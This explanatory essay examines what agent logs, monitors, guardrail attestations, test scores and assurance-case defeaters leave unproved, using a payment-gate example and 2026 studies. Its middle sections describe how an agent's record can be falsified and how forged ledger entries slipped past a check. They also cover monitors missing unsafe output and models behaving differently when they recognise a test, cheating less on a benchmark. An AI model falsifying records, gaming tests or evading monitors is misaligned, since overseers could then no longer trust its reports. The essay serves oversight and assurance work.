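*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much people and models can learn from the records that real agent software keeps. A *harness* is the program that runs an agent. It passes messages between the model and its tools, and usually writes the record. The researchers ran five coding harnesses on fourteen programming tasks, with 140 runs in the main set. Language models from three vendors and a human panel then read the records and answered questions about what the agent did, what was wrong with the code, whether the agent fixed it, and whether anyone had altered the record. A program labelled each passage they cited according to who had written it.

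Dai and colleagues also audited the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, and in all of them only the harness wrote the records. None kept a tamper-evident record that an outsider could check against something the harness had not written. Three had a partial version, an audit log that a reader could use only by trusting the harness, and the other thirteen had nothing of the kind. Fourteen of the sixteen either kept no lasting record of a session or rewrote or deleted the record in normal use.

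Language models did this scoring. A model from a second vendor also found no framework with such a record. The two models' scores on this point differed for only one framework, aider. One model found a partial version there, but the people who re-judged it found none. All sixteen frameworks have public source code, so the result does not cover closed products such as Claude Code.

The three models correctly named the fault in the code in 91%, 81% and 74% of the main runs. They were much worse at judging their evidence. The share they claimed was independently confirmed was 18 to 55 percentage points higher than the labels justified. When the researchers altered copies of the records, the best model detected only half of the alterations. The two models that named the fault most often could not identify what a harness had left out.

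In another test, the researchers made a harness falsify its record while it ran. In fourteen runs it omitted the model's first reply, and in fourteen others it added a false statement that every test had passed. The harness's hash chain verified in all 28 runs because it covered whatever the harness wrote. The model that was best at naming faults quoted the false statement as the agent's own report in all fourteen runs that contained it, though it labeled the statement unconfirmed.

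### What a second writer changed

Dai and colleagues then added a second log, which they call a ledger, that the harness does not control. It records every message between the harness and the model, every process that starts on the machine and every file that changes. A program compares the ledger with the harness's record to find events the record omits, as well as entries that were invented or changed and so have no match in the ledger.

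| Test | Alterations found | Clean records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The harness falsifies its record as it runs | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| New records, which the researchers had not read when they wrote the rules (five formats) | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| Three harnesses with a third vendor's model, all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |

The single false alarm in the middle row makes the method look better than it is. The rules need exceptions for text that a harness legitimately writes by itself, and the researchers added some of these exceptions after reading the records. With only the exceptions they had named in advance, the program would have flagged 37 of the 115 clean records. The last row is better evidence because the researchers settled everything, including the exceptions, beforehand.

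That last test also found omissions that nobody had planted, which shows that a record can be incomplete even if nobody intends to deceive. The saved records from SWE-agent, one of the harnesses, left out 37 of the 412 tool calls that the model had sent, affecting 19 of its 28 runs. In 21 of the 37 cases, the model had sent several calls at once, which SWE-agent rejects.

Giving the readers the ledger changed their success at naming the fault by at most two points on the main runs. Dai and colleagues did not ask readers who had the ledger to look for alterations, so the gains in the table come from the mechanical comparison.

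A determined cheat could exploit weaknesses in the comparison. The researchers gave a model the rules and the ledger, and asked it to write 100 false entries that would pass. The program caught all 65 that contained new text, but let through all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the record. After the first 50 attempts, the researchers wrote a stricter version. It caught all of the next 50, but it also flagged two of 21 clean records from one harness that the original version had passed.

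A second log also helps only if it records something that would reveal the false result. In one experiment, the harness changed a failed test result to a pass before showing it to the model. The log of messages to the model contained the same false result as the harness's record. The log of processes revealed the failure in all eleven runs where this happened, because it recorded the test program's exit code, the number the program returns when it finishes, which still indicated failure.

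The operator who runs the harness could also rewrite a ledger kept on its own machines. To check for this, Dai and colleagues obtained the model provider's copies of all 708 calls in the last set of runs, and every copy matched the ledger. The tasks lasted at most seven minutes and involved only one operator, so we don't yet know how well this check works in a company where agents run for days. But the result fits Zhao's proof. The buyer of the payment gate needs a record that neither the agent nor the vendor writes, such as the bank's.

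### How to count what is missing

With a second record, the buyer can measure how complete the first one is. Brömme suggests a coverage ratio:

C = M / N_expected

Here N_expected is the number of events that should be in the log, and M is how many of them have a matching entry.

Suppose the bank statement lists 200 payments by the agent in March, and an auditor can match 190 of them to receipts from the gate. Coverage is 190/200, or 95%, and ten payments have no receipt. If the vendor instead takes N_expected from the gate's own log, which contains only those 190 receipts, coverage is 190/190, or 100%. The ten payments without receipts are then missing from both the numerator and the denominator. Brömme therefore wants the expected events defined independently of what the agent reports.

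The auditor also has to match each payment to a receipt, because totals can agree by accident. If the gate had issued ten extra receipts for payments that the bank never made, there would be 200 receipts and 200 payments, and the log would look complete.

Even a ratio of 95% does not support a claim about every payment, since all ten of the missing payments could have gone to a fraudster. A ratio of 100% does not support that claim either if the agent also has a company credit card, because purchases made with the card would not be on the bank statement.

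Sometimes nobody has a full count of what the agent did. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, adapts *capture-recapture*, which ecologists use to estimate animal populations. Suppose one log lists 80 actions, a separate record lists 60, and 48 appear in both. Together they show 92 different actions. The log contains 48 of the 60 actions in the other record, or 80%. If the two miss actions independently of each other, the log's 80 entries should be about 80% of the total, which makes the total about 100 and leaves about eight actions in neither.

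Theodoro tested this by replaying recorded agent sessions while repeatedly cutting off the components that forward the logs. The estimate of the number of actions combined those logs with a record of the state the agents left the system in. Its 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs because of technical problems. If those count as failures, the result no longer establishes the study's target success rate of 90%.

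The record of the final state was essential. When the interval was calculated from only the forwarded logs, which failed at the same times, it contained the true number in just 10 of the 277 runs. Two logs that lose the same entries still match, so the total looks smaller than it is.

The estimate can also fail without warning. In a simulation, Theodoro made the logs a fifth more likely to lose the actions that the final state could not reveal. The interval then contained the true number only 19% of the time but was barely wider than before. An agent that hid its actions selectively could produce a similar pattern, and the live test included no such agent. The method estimates only how many actions are missing, so the company cannot use it to find out whether anyone approved them.

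## What do a monitor's alerts, silence and test scores leave unproved?

Even a complete record of an agent's payments does not show which of them went to fraudsters. Suppose the company therefore adds a monitor, a language model that reads each invoice and raises an alert when it detects signs of fraud. A month passes without an alert, and the vendor announces that the agent is safe. That conclusion depends on four separate claims:

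- The monitor ran on every invoice.
- It detects fraud.
- It detects fraud as well in the company's daily business as it did in tests.
- The agent's payments are safe.

Evidence that a monitor runs on every invoice does not show that it detects fraud, since it can still miss half the cases. Catching every fraud in a test does not show that it will catch a new kind. Even a monitor that never missed a fraud would not stop the agent from paying a genuine invoice twice.

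### Proving that a guardrail ran

A *guardrail* is software that checks an agent's inputs, actions or responses. If it can block them, it is also a gate. People who use another company's agent usually have to trust the company's claim that the guardrail is switched on. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a system that lets the developer prove the guardrail is on without revealing how the agent works.

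The developer puts an open-source guardrail inside a wrapper program and starts the wrapper in a trusted execution environment, which computes a hash of its code. The developer then loads the private agent, and all the agent's inputs and outputs pass through the wrapper. For each response, the environment signs a report tied to the user's message and the response. The user can check this report against the wrapper's public code.

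Jin and colleagues tried to cheat this check by changing a line of the guardrail, a random byte of the report, or the response that the user received. Verification exposed all 210 attempts. The system made the guardrail and the agent 25% to 38% slower. It also needed a machine that cost $0.19 per hour, about 18 times as much as an ordinary one.

This is good evidence for the first claim, but it has gaps. The environment does not measure the private agent, so a flaw in the wrapper could let the agent bypass the guardrail. The attestation also did not cover the language models that made the guardrails' judgments, which ran on outside services in these experiments.

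### What the guardrail let through

*Recall* is the share of target cases that a guardrail flags, and *precision* is the share of its flags that are right. Jin and colleagues measured both for Llama Guard 3, which looks for unsafe content, and Loki, which checks facts by searching the web.

| Guardrail | Category | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Unsafe content | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
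| Llama Guard 3 | Safe content | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Loki | False statements | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Loki | True statements | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.67 |

A guardrail with a recall of 0.54 stops about 54 of every 100 unsafe responses and lets about 46 through. Those 46 all carry a valid attestation because the guardrail ran on each of them, so a user who took the attestation as a mark of safety would trust them all.

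A vendor could also truthfully advertise an F1 score of 0.88 for this guardrail, but that is its score for recognising safe content. A buyer who wants to know how well it catches unsafe content needs its score for unsafe content, which is 0.56.

Many alerts are also false. Llama Guard 3's precision of 0.59 means that 41 of every 100 alerts in the test were wrong, and the proportion would be much higher if unsafe content were rarer. The model wrongly flagged about 11% of the safe content. If its error rates stayed the same on 10,000 responses, of which 100 were unsafe, it would flag 54 unsafe responses and about 1,089 safe ones, so fewer than one alert in twenty would be right. Precision was higher in the test because roughly 23% of the examples were unsafe, as the scores in the table imply. An alert is therefore a reason to look at a case, but a count of alerts is a poor measure of how much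 an agent misbehaves.

Average scores also do not show how a guardrail performs against someone trying to defeat it. The system requires the guardrail's code to be public, so a dishonest developer can study it for weaknesses. Jin and colleagues describe a financial news agent that presents a valid proof while misleading its customers with false advice. They warn that the proof "should not yet be interpreted or advertised as proof of safety". They advise users to ask for proof that a well-tested guardrail ran, but expect most casual users to rely on the community's judgment of which guardrails are good.

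### What a month without alerts means

A month without alerts may mean that there was no fraud, that the monitor missed it, or that some invoices never reached the monitor. If the monitor has a recall of 0.54, it has a 46% chance of missing a given fraud. If misses are independent, the chance of missing every fraud is about 10% for three frauds and about 2% for five. The misses probably aren't independent if one fraudster sends five versions of the same invoice, because a monitor that misses the first is likely to miss the others.

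Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) concerns AI systems that covertly work against their own developers. It lists "this was never attempted" and "reasoning about it would be detected" as two separate claims that a developer must be able to make. An empty list of alerts supports the first claim only as far as the developer has shown that the monitor would detect an attempt.

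monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, divide the question further. They want outside evaluators, working inside AI companies, to check separately whether monitors cover every place where the company uses its agents, whether they would detect an agent running out of control, and whether the monitors themselves are trustworthy. A company could have an excellent monitor and still learn nothing from its silence about a team that never installed it.

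A developer can report a monitor's count without overclaiming. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute published counts of how often models had tried to cheat in its evaluations. Its researchers had revised their monitor several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on examples of cheating that people had found by hand. They warned that it could still miss cases and told readers to treat the counts as lower bounds. Reducing false alarms mattered because a count that includes many of them could be higher than the true number.

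### What 300 successes in a row show

Suppose the vendor tests the fraud monitor on 300 fraudulent invoices and it catches them all. The true miss rate could still be above zero. If the monitor misses a fraction *p* of frauds and the trials are independent, the chance that it catches all *n* is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

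p ≈ 3/n

By what statisticians call the rule of three, 300 trials without a miss give a 95% upper bound on the miss rate of 3/300, or about 1%. A monitor that missed 1% of frauds would pass such a test about one time in twenty, and a worse monitor would pass less often. To bring the bound down to 0.1%, the vendor would need about 3,000 trials without a miss. The forty attempts on the payment gate give a bound of about 7%.

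These bounds depend on conditions that the score does not show:

- **The trials are independent.** If the 300 invoices are ten versions each of thirty frauds, they may be worth little more than thirty trials, and the bound rises to about 10%.
- **The monitor stays the same.** If the vendor adjusted it after each miss until it caught all 300, the final score shows that the adjustments worked on those invoices. The vendor needs new ones to estimate the miss rate.
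- **Deployment resembles the trials.** The bound covers frauds like the ones in the test. A fraudster who looks for the monitor's weak spots will not send a typical sample.

The last condition is an assumption about the world outside the test, so more trials of the same kind cannot establish it. The forty attempts on the gate have the same problem, because the testers chose the routes themselves and nobody knows what share of real attacks would use them.

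Test scores can stay the same while behaviour in use gets worse. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of models that researchers had trained to sound warm. These models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely than the originals to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores were similar.

### When the model recognises the test

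*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. An agent that recognises a test may behave differently, so the test may not show how often it misbehaves in real use or whether a monitor would detect it. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which has made it harder to test them reliably before release.

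AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of the runs of one pre-release test.

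That figure measures how often the model considered the possibility, not how often it then acted differently. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's own audit, signs inside Mythos 5.2 linked its awareness of a test to a concrete choice. The figure for Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, was 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic does not say in which direction the awareness changed the models' choices, or by how much. Without that information, a reader cannot tell whether the audit made the models look safer or less safe than they are.

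It isn't obvious whether agents behave better in safety tests or in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how OpenAI's agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose changed its success rate substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was incorrect.

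A small experiment on an Anthropic model seems to conflict with this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task where it could take a forbidden shortcut. Its cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% when peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The previous version's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the chart covers only one task. The added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so the result may fit Hsu and Arnesen's finding that beliefs about a test's purpose matter more than knowing it is a test.

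More realistic tests help with part of the problem. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes test runs that none of the models tested could reliably distinguish from real-use data, but it still lists evaluation awareness and the range of scenarios as limitations.

In April 2026, AISI reported that neither of two Anthropic models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, had spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research in its tests. It called this encouraging but, for the same two reasons, "not sufficient" to conclude that models will never undermine such work in real conditions. This is a good statement of what the evidence leaves unproved because it names the conclusion readers might draw and explains why the tests don't support it.

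### From detection to safety

Even a monitor that works as well in daily use as in tests only detects problems. If it correctly flags a fraudulent payment an hour after the bank has sent the money, the company has still lost $4,800. To claim that payments are safe, the vendor also needs evidence that someone reads the alerts, can tell real ones from false ones, and can stop a payment in time. monika_j and Hobbhahn deliberately omit tools for containing damage from their list because they ask only whether people would notice and disclose an incident.

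A claim that a system is safe also covers harms that its monitor was not built to find. A fraud monitor's perfect score, for example, is not evidence about whether the system makes duplicate payments or leaks account details. Bengio and colleagues point out that testing before release cannot anticipate every way a system may fail.

### Monitors that read a model's reasoning

Some monitors read a model's *chain of thought*, the text it writes while working towards an answer. This text seems to offer better evidence than actions alone, because it may reveal a plan before the model carries it out. But a readable plan might not reflect how the model reached its answer, and a monitor might misjudge it. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, distinguish four properties:

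| Property | Question |
|---|---|
| Reasoning visibility | Can an observer see the reasoning? |
| Mechanistic faithfulness | Does the reasoning reflect the computation that produced the answer? |
| Behavioural monitorability | Can a particular monitor detect the target behaviour in new cases better than a simple baseline? |
| Mechanistic localisability | Can researchers find a compact part of the model that controls the behaviour? |

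Li and colleagues ran two case studies to show that evidence for one property does not establish the others.

In the first study, the model DeepSeek-14B analysed 200 pieces of code for security vulnerabilities. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the model's internal activity as it reread its analyses. The probes identified quite accurately which reasoning steps an analysis contained, but so did a classifier that saw only the text. The probes' accuracy therefore does not show that the reasoning matched the computation behind the answer.

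The researchers then removed the part of the model's internal activity that a probe had linked to identifying a vulnerability. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed random parts. The step of identifying a vulnerability also disappeared from 13 of the 27 analyses that had contained it. These results suggest that the internal activity influences the answer, but the samples are small and the first result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051).

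A jury of three OpenAI models then judged whether each analysis was correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury had the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. It matched the human label on 42% of 59 new cases, whereas always answering "correct" would have matched on 53%. Across DeepSeek-14B and two larger models, the jury labelled only four of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

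In one case, a program measured a piece of text and copied it using functions that all stopped at the same end-of-text character, so the copy would fit in the memory reserved for it. DeepSeek-14B wrote that a hidden end-of-text character would make the program reserve too little memory. The jury unanimously accepted this argument, but both human reviewers rejected it.

The jury scored 66% against a baseline of 53% when it only had to separate correct analyses from all others, although the difference could be chance. A second jury, with models from three companies, did better on this simpler question in an exploratory test. A human expert with the same materials agreed moderately well with the original human labels, while the first jury agreed only slightly. The first jury's poor result is therefore evidence about the jury and does not show that the model's reasoning was unfaithful.

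**A monitor that succeeded.** In the second study, Li and colleagues gave DeepSeek-14B 398 multiple-choice questions, with and without a statement that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. With the statement, the model chose that answer 112 times, including on 48 questions it had answered correctly without the statement.

The researchers asked GPT-5.4 to identify which of 22 answers the professor's opinion had changed. Half had changed, and GPT-5.4 classified all 22 correctly. The 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from 84.6% to 100%, so it could be wrong about 15% of the time on cases like these. The 22 cases also came from a set that the researchers had selected using an earlier analysis of the model's internal activity, so they do not represent all the questions.

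GPT-5.4 could have scored 22 out of 22 without the reasoning, using a rule that looked only at the final answer, because every changed answer was the professor's wrong one and every unchanged answer was correct. The monitor also had the answer key, which a company monitoring a working agent would rarely have.

The researchers next looked for a part of the model that controlled the behaviour. In seven tests, they copied internal activity from runs without the professor's opinion into runs with it, and checked whether this restored the correct answer more in changed cases than in comparison cases. A promising difference in one broad search disappeared in follow-up tests. The mechanism may be spread across the model, or the methods may have been too weak to find it. About 73% of the written reasoning in the selected cases mentioned the professor's opinion, but a mention does not show that the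 opinion influenced the answer in the way the text describes.

### Can a monitor be useful if the reasoning is unfaithful?

Emmons and colleagues, whose work Li and colleagues discuss, argue that the value of monitoring a model in use depends on whether the monitor can detect bad behaviour, not on whether the model's reasoning is faithful. This is reasonable, since a smoke alarm is worth having even if it doesn't show how the fire started. 凤凰网科技 reports that AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

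Li and colleagues agree that imperfect monitoring can be useful, but they object to treating faithful reasoning as evidence that a monitor works, or a working monitor as evidence that the reasoning is faithful. The argument that monitoring is useful supports a claim such as "this monitor flags this behaviour at this rate in cases like these". It does not support the claim that "the reasoning shows why the agent made the payment", or the assumption that an agent with innocent-looking reasoning has done nothing wrong.

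Better monitors might detect more misbehaviour, but they could do it from the answers alone, as GPT-5.4 could have done, so the distinction would remain. Li and colleagues add that once a monitor judges better than people do, its agreement with human labels can no longer prove its accuracy. Researchers would then need another check, such as running the reported attack on the code to see whether it works. According to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), many monitoring techniques are new and people understand little about how well they work or where they fail.

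### Marking the links that nobody has tested

Li and colleagues propose that researchers attach a *licensing statement* to every claim about monitoring a model's reasoning, to show which conclusions the evidence allows. In it, researchers name the property claimed and the material examined, then mark each necessary link in the evidence as supported, unsupported or assumed. The example in the paper uses evidence from the second study and concerns a university that wants to know whether a tutoring assistant defers to false claims by authorities.

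| Link | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| From the model's computation to its reasoning | Unsupported | Most of the reasoning mentions the authority, but the tests did not show that it reflects the computation. |
| From the reasoning to the answer | Assumed | Nobody tested whether the answer depends on the reasoning. Editing the reasoning could show this. |
| From the reasoning and answer to the monitor's verdict | Supported | GPT-5.4 was right in 22 of 22 cases. |

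The university can use the monitor to flag influenced answers in similar cases, because the evidence supports the link this requires. Until someone tests the assumed link, it can treat the answers as based on the reasoning only conditionally. It should not show students the reasoning as an account of how the assistant reached its answer, because that conclusion depends on the unsupported link. That link could still hold, since the tests may have been inconclusive.

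A mark of "supported" is just as easy to misread. In this example it rests on 22 selected cases, an answer key and a task that a much simpler rule could do equally well. In their full template, Li and colleagues ask for the comparison with a simpler rule and for how the researchers chose the cases. Readers need both to judge how strong the evidence behind the mark is.

The payment vendor could use the same marks for its fraud monitor. An attestation would support the link from the monitor's published code to the code that ran, and a test on new invoices would support the link from fraud to alerts under test conditions. The link from the test to the company's daily business would remain assumed. Li and colleagues want a way to test every assumed link. The company could mix harmless fake frauds in with its real invoices and count how many the monitor catches.

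## How does looking for defeaters reveal what is unproved?

Researchers who fill in Li and colleagues' proposed licensing statement can mark only the links they have thought of. The payment gate's vendor might mark every link from the clerk's approval to the signed receipt as supported and never consider that the agent also has a company credit card. Engineers search for defeaters, or reasons for doubt, to find such gaps.

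### Where the idea came from

In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin argued that most real arguments do not work like logical proofs, because exceptions can overturn their conclusions. In one of his examples, a man called Harry was born in Bermuda, and people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects, so presumably Harry is a British subject. *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence* (Verheij, 2009) explains that "presumably" is the *qualifier*, which indicates how strongly the argument supports the claim. A *rebuttal* is an exceptional circumstance that would block the conclusion, such as Harry's parents being foreigners or Harry having become an American. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* notes that Toulmin was building on the work of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

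Toulmin treated both exceptions as rebuttals, but the philosopher John Pollock later distinguished two ways of defeating an argument. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, he defines a *rebutting defeater* as a reason to think that the conclusion is false. Someone who has seen only white swans may conclude that all swans are white, and a black swan rebuts this. An *undercutting defeater* is a reason to doubt the inference, without suggesting that the conclusion is false. If an ornithologist, Herbert, says that not all swans are white, and a reliable friend says that Herbert is incompetent, Herbert may still be right by luck, but his word is no longer a good reason to think so.

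Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, brought both kinds into assurance cases. They added a third, the *undermining defeater*, which they credit to Henry Prakken. It is a reason to think that the evidence itself is wrong. If Harry was born in London, the argument from his birth in Bermuda fails, although he may well be British.

| Type | What it attacks | Example for the payment gate |
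|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | The bank statement shows a payment that nobody approved. |
| Undercutting | The step from the evidence to the claim | The receipts cover only payments that pass through the gate, and the agent has another way to pay. |
| Undermining | The evidence | A thief has the signing key and could have forged the receipts. |

Rewording the argument can change a doubt's type. Suppose the vendor's testers tried their forty attacks on an older version of the gate. If the evidence reads "the gate passed the tests", the doubt is about the inference from the old version to the current one. If it reads "the current version passed the tests", the evidence is false. The type matters little as long as the searcher looks in all three places.

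### Ruling out doubts one at a time

Goodenough and colleagues apply *eliminative induction*, an idea from the seventeenth-century philosopher Francis Bacon, to assurance cases, and call their method *eliminative argumentation*. On this view, finding reasons to doubt a claim and ruling them out justifies more confidence in it.

Their worked example is a small program made up of four blocks of code. The claim is that no block contains an error so bad that the block fails every time it runs. Engineers run one test, which passes through blocks 1, 2 and 4 without failing. Goodenough and colleagues then list eight defeaters:

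- **Four rebutting defeaters**, one for each block, are that the block contains such an error. The test rules this out for three blocks, but nobody has run block 3.
- **Three undermining defeaters** are that the engineers misjudged whether the test succeeded, that the result belongs to a different version, and that the record of which blocks ran is wrong. The engineers have not ruled out any of these.
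- **One undercutting defeater** is that a block could run successfully and still contain such an error. The definition of the error rules this out.

The four remaining defeaters are a list of what the test leaves unproved. Three would be easy to miss because they concern the test rather than the program.

Under this method, a test that rules out no defeater adds no support for a claim, even if the test succeeds. The vendor would learn nothing about the credit card from its forty attacks on the gate, however many times it repeated them.

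Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation*, later applied the method step by step to an air traffic control case.

### A defeater needs its own argument

Anyone can raise a doubt, so engineers need a way to decide which doubts are justified. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) set out rules for this in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*. Assurance 2.0 is the approach to assurance cases that Bloomfield and Rushby proposed earlier.

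A reviewer can attach a doubt to any part of the case, including another doubt, and the doubt may be as vague as "I think there's something missing here". Until someone resolves it, the claim it affects counts as *unsupported*, and so does every claim that depends on that one, up to the top of the case. An unsupported claim may still be true. The vendor's claim, for instance, may be true even if a thief forged the receipts.

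To resolve the doubt, the team makes it more specific and builds an argument, with its own evidence, to confirm or refute it. If they confirm the doubt, they must change the case and perhaps the system, unless they judge the flaw small enough to accept. If they refute it, the original claim stands.

One way to refute a defeater is to find a defeater for it. In Pollock's swan example, if Herbert is incompetent, his remark no longer counts against the belief that all swans are white. But repeating the original claim does not refute a defeater. If a reviewer writes "some payments may be unapproved", the vendor needs new evidence to answer "no, they are all approved".

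Bloomfield and colleagues illustrate this with a newly installed electric light. The case that it works is that the bulb, the switch and the wiring are all in order. A reviewer objects that this covers only the present, since any of the three might soon fail. The electrician answers that the bulb is an LED, which has a long life, but nobody has investigated how long the switch or the wiring will last. The objection therefore remains unresolved, the claim that the light works becomes unsupported, and the team has to extend the case to cover future failures. The search for defeaters has shown that the claim was ambiguous, because "works" could mean "works now" or "will go on working".

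The team can keep a defeater in the record after dealing with it. A refuted defeater stays as commentary, so that a later reviewer with the same worry can see the answer. If the team confirmed a defeater and fixed the problem, they should add a note explaining the defeater and the fix, because the defeater may make little sense beside the revised case. Some people prefer to read only the finished argument. Bloomfield and colleagues quote another colleague, Shankar, who thinks that "an assurance argument is a brief, not a debate". The software that goes with the method can hide the defeaters and notes from such readers.

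### Arguing the opposite case

People who write an assurance case tend to look for evidence in its favour, which is called *confirmation bias*. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes how counterclaims and *counter-cases* in Assurance 2.0 are meant to reduce this bias. A counter-case is an argument for the opposite of the claim. For the payment gate, it would be an argument that an unapproved payment can reach the bank.

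A counter-case makes someone responsible for finding failures. It also requires much less proof, because an opponent only has to show that the bulb, the switch or the wiring is faulty, while the electrician has to show that all three are sound. To refute the counter-case, the electrician has to rule out every possible fault, so each fault not ruled out is a gap in the original case.

Bloomfield and colleagues argue that looking for defeaters counters confirmation bias, but they do not measure whether it does. A vendor who writes both the case and the counter-case can make the counter-case weak. Having someone with no stake in the sale write the counter-case would help.

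### Eight doubts about the payment gate

The gate's vendor claims that no payment from the agent reaches the bank unless someone in the finance team has approved it. A counter-case might start with three ways this could fail: the payment bypasses the gate, the gate releases it without an approval, or the approval is not what it seems. Asking what could be wrong with the receipts and tests raises more doubts.

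The table sorts eight doubts into five outcomes. The sorting is an invented illustration, not a standard, and all the evidence in it is made up.

| Doubt | Outcome | What the vendor does or writes |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk approves one account number and the gate pays another. | Refuted by evidence | The gate takes every payment detail from the finance system's record of the approval, as a code review confirms. |
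| The testers tried their forty attacks on an older version. | Refuted by evidence | The testers repeat the attacks on the current version, and the gate stops them all. |
| The agent can also pay with a company credit card. | Claim narrowed | "No payment *passes the gate* unless someone in the finance team has approved it." |
| A thief has the gate's signing key. | Assumption assigned to the vendor's security team | The team keeps the key in a device that records each use, and must report any theft. |
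| Somebody else approves payments with the clerk's password. | Assumption assigned to the buyer's IT department | The department requires a physical security token as well as a password. |
| The gate has a flaw that the forty attacks did not reveal. | Doubt passed on for risk assessment | The vendor lists what the testers tried and why they stopped. |
| Someone swaps the agent's language model for another. | Non-claim stated | "The receipts do not show which model proposed the payment." |
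| The invoice is false. | Non-claim stated | "We do not show that the invoice is genuine." |

The first refutation depends on the approval record being correct. A reviewer could raise a second doubt, that the agent might edit the record after the clerk has approved the payment. If it did, the code review would no longer settle the first doubt, because the gate would copy the wrong account number. To refute the second doubt and restore the first refutation, the vendor would have to show that the agent cannot write to the finance system.

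The vendor can respond to the credit card in the two ways that Goodenough and colleagues see for a system that sometimes fails in the cold, which are to fix the system or to change the claim so that the failure is irrelevant. The company could take the card away from the agent, which would remove this doubt about the wider claim. If the vendor narrows the claim instead, it should add a non-claim about payments that bypass the gate, or buyers may not notice the change. A buyer who needs control over all of the agent's spending may find the narrower claim much less useful.

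Naming someone responsible for an assumption tells the buyer whom to ask for evidence and who should give warning if the assumption fails, but it does not make the assumption true. Nobody is responsible in this way for the possibility of a missed flaw. More testing can reduce that doubt but not remove it, so somebody has to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

The last two doubts do not defeat the vendor's claim. The gate checks for an approval whichever model proposes the payment, and a payment on a false invoice can still have a clerk's approval. But both doubts would defeat the old slogan, "verified safe payments", and a buyer may still read the new claim to mean the same thing. A vendor that looks only for ways its own claim could be false will miss them. It should also search for defeaters of what a buyer is likely to infer, and turn the doubts that only this second search finds into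 non-claims.

### A checklist from real safety cases

Bloomfield and colleagues explain how to handle a defeater once someone has raised it, but leave the systematic search for defeaters to a separate document. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), engineers often deal with defeaters only implicitly, by questioning their own arguments as they write. The project behind the templates ran workshops to help find defeaters.

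Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, offer a checklist. They searched papers from 2004 to 2024 for published safety arguments that included defeaters, and added arguments that their own team had written about small drones. This gave them six safety arguments from ten papers. Two of them independently labelled the defeaters, then agreed on seven categories. Their examples all concern drones:

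| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Logical fallacies | The drone has flown successfully before, so every part of it works. |
| Context | The pilot miscalculates how long the mission will take. |
| Validity of evidence | The tests of the maximum safe wind speed left out turbulence. |
| Requirements | Nobody designed the diagnostics to check the communications system. |
| Structure | A short circuit damages the transmitter, and there is no backup. |
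| Adversaries | Somebody jams the communications on purpose. |
| Uncertainty | Something unforeseen makes the drone misidentify an obstacle. |

The categories classify defeaters by where they come from, whereas Pollock's types classify them by which part of the argument they damage. Someone looking for defeaters can use both. For example, the category "adversaries" would prompt the vendor to ask how a thief might attack the claim, the receipts, and the inference from the receipts to the claim.

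The checklist has had little testing. Gohar and colleagues tried it on one more safety case, for a system that authorises drone flights, but they did not compare what people find with and without it, and they left user studies to future work. Some of the categories came from the same field as the trial, so it provides little evidence about how the checklist would work for AI oversight tools. The category for adversaries has only one subtype, malicious intent, although many of the doubts about a payment gate concern fraudsters and thieves. Gohar and colleagues also warn that people who follow fixed categories may stop thinking of new kinds of defeater.

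### Writing a defeater down properly

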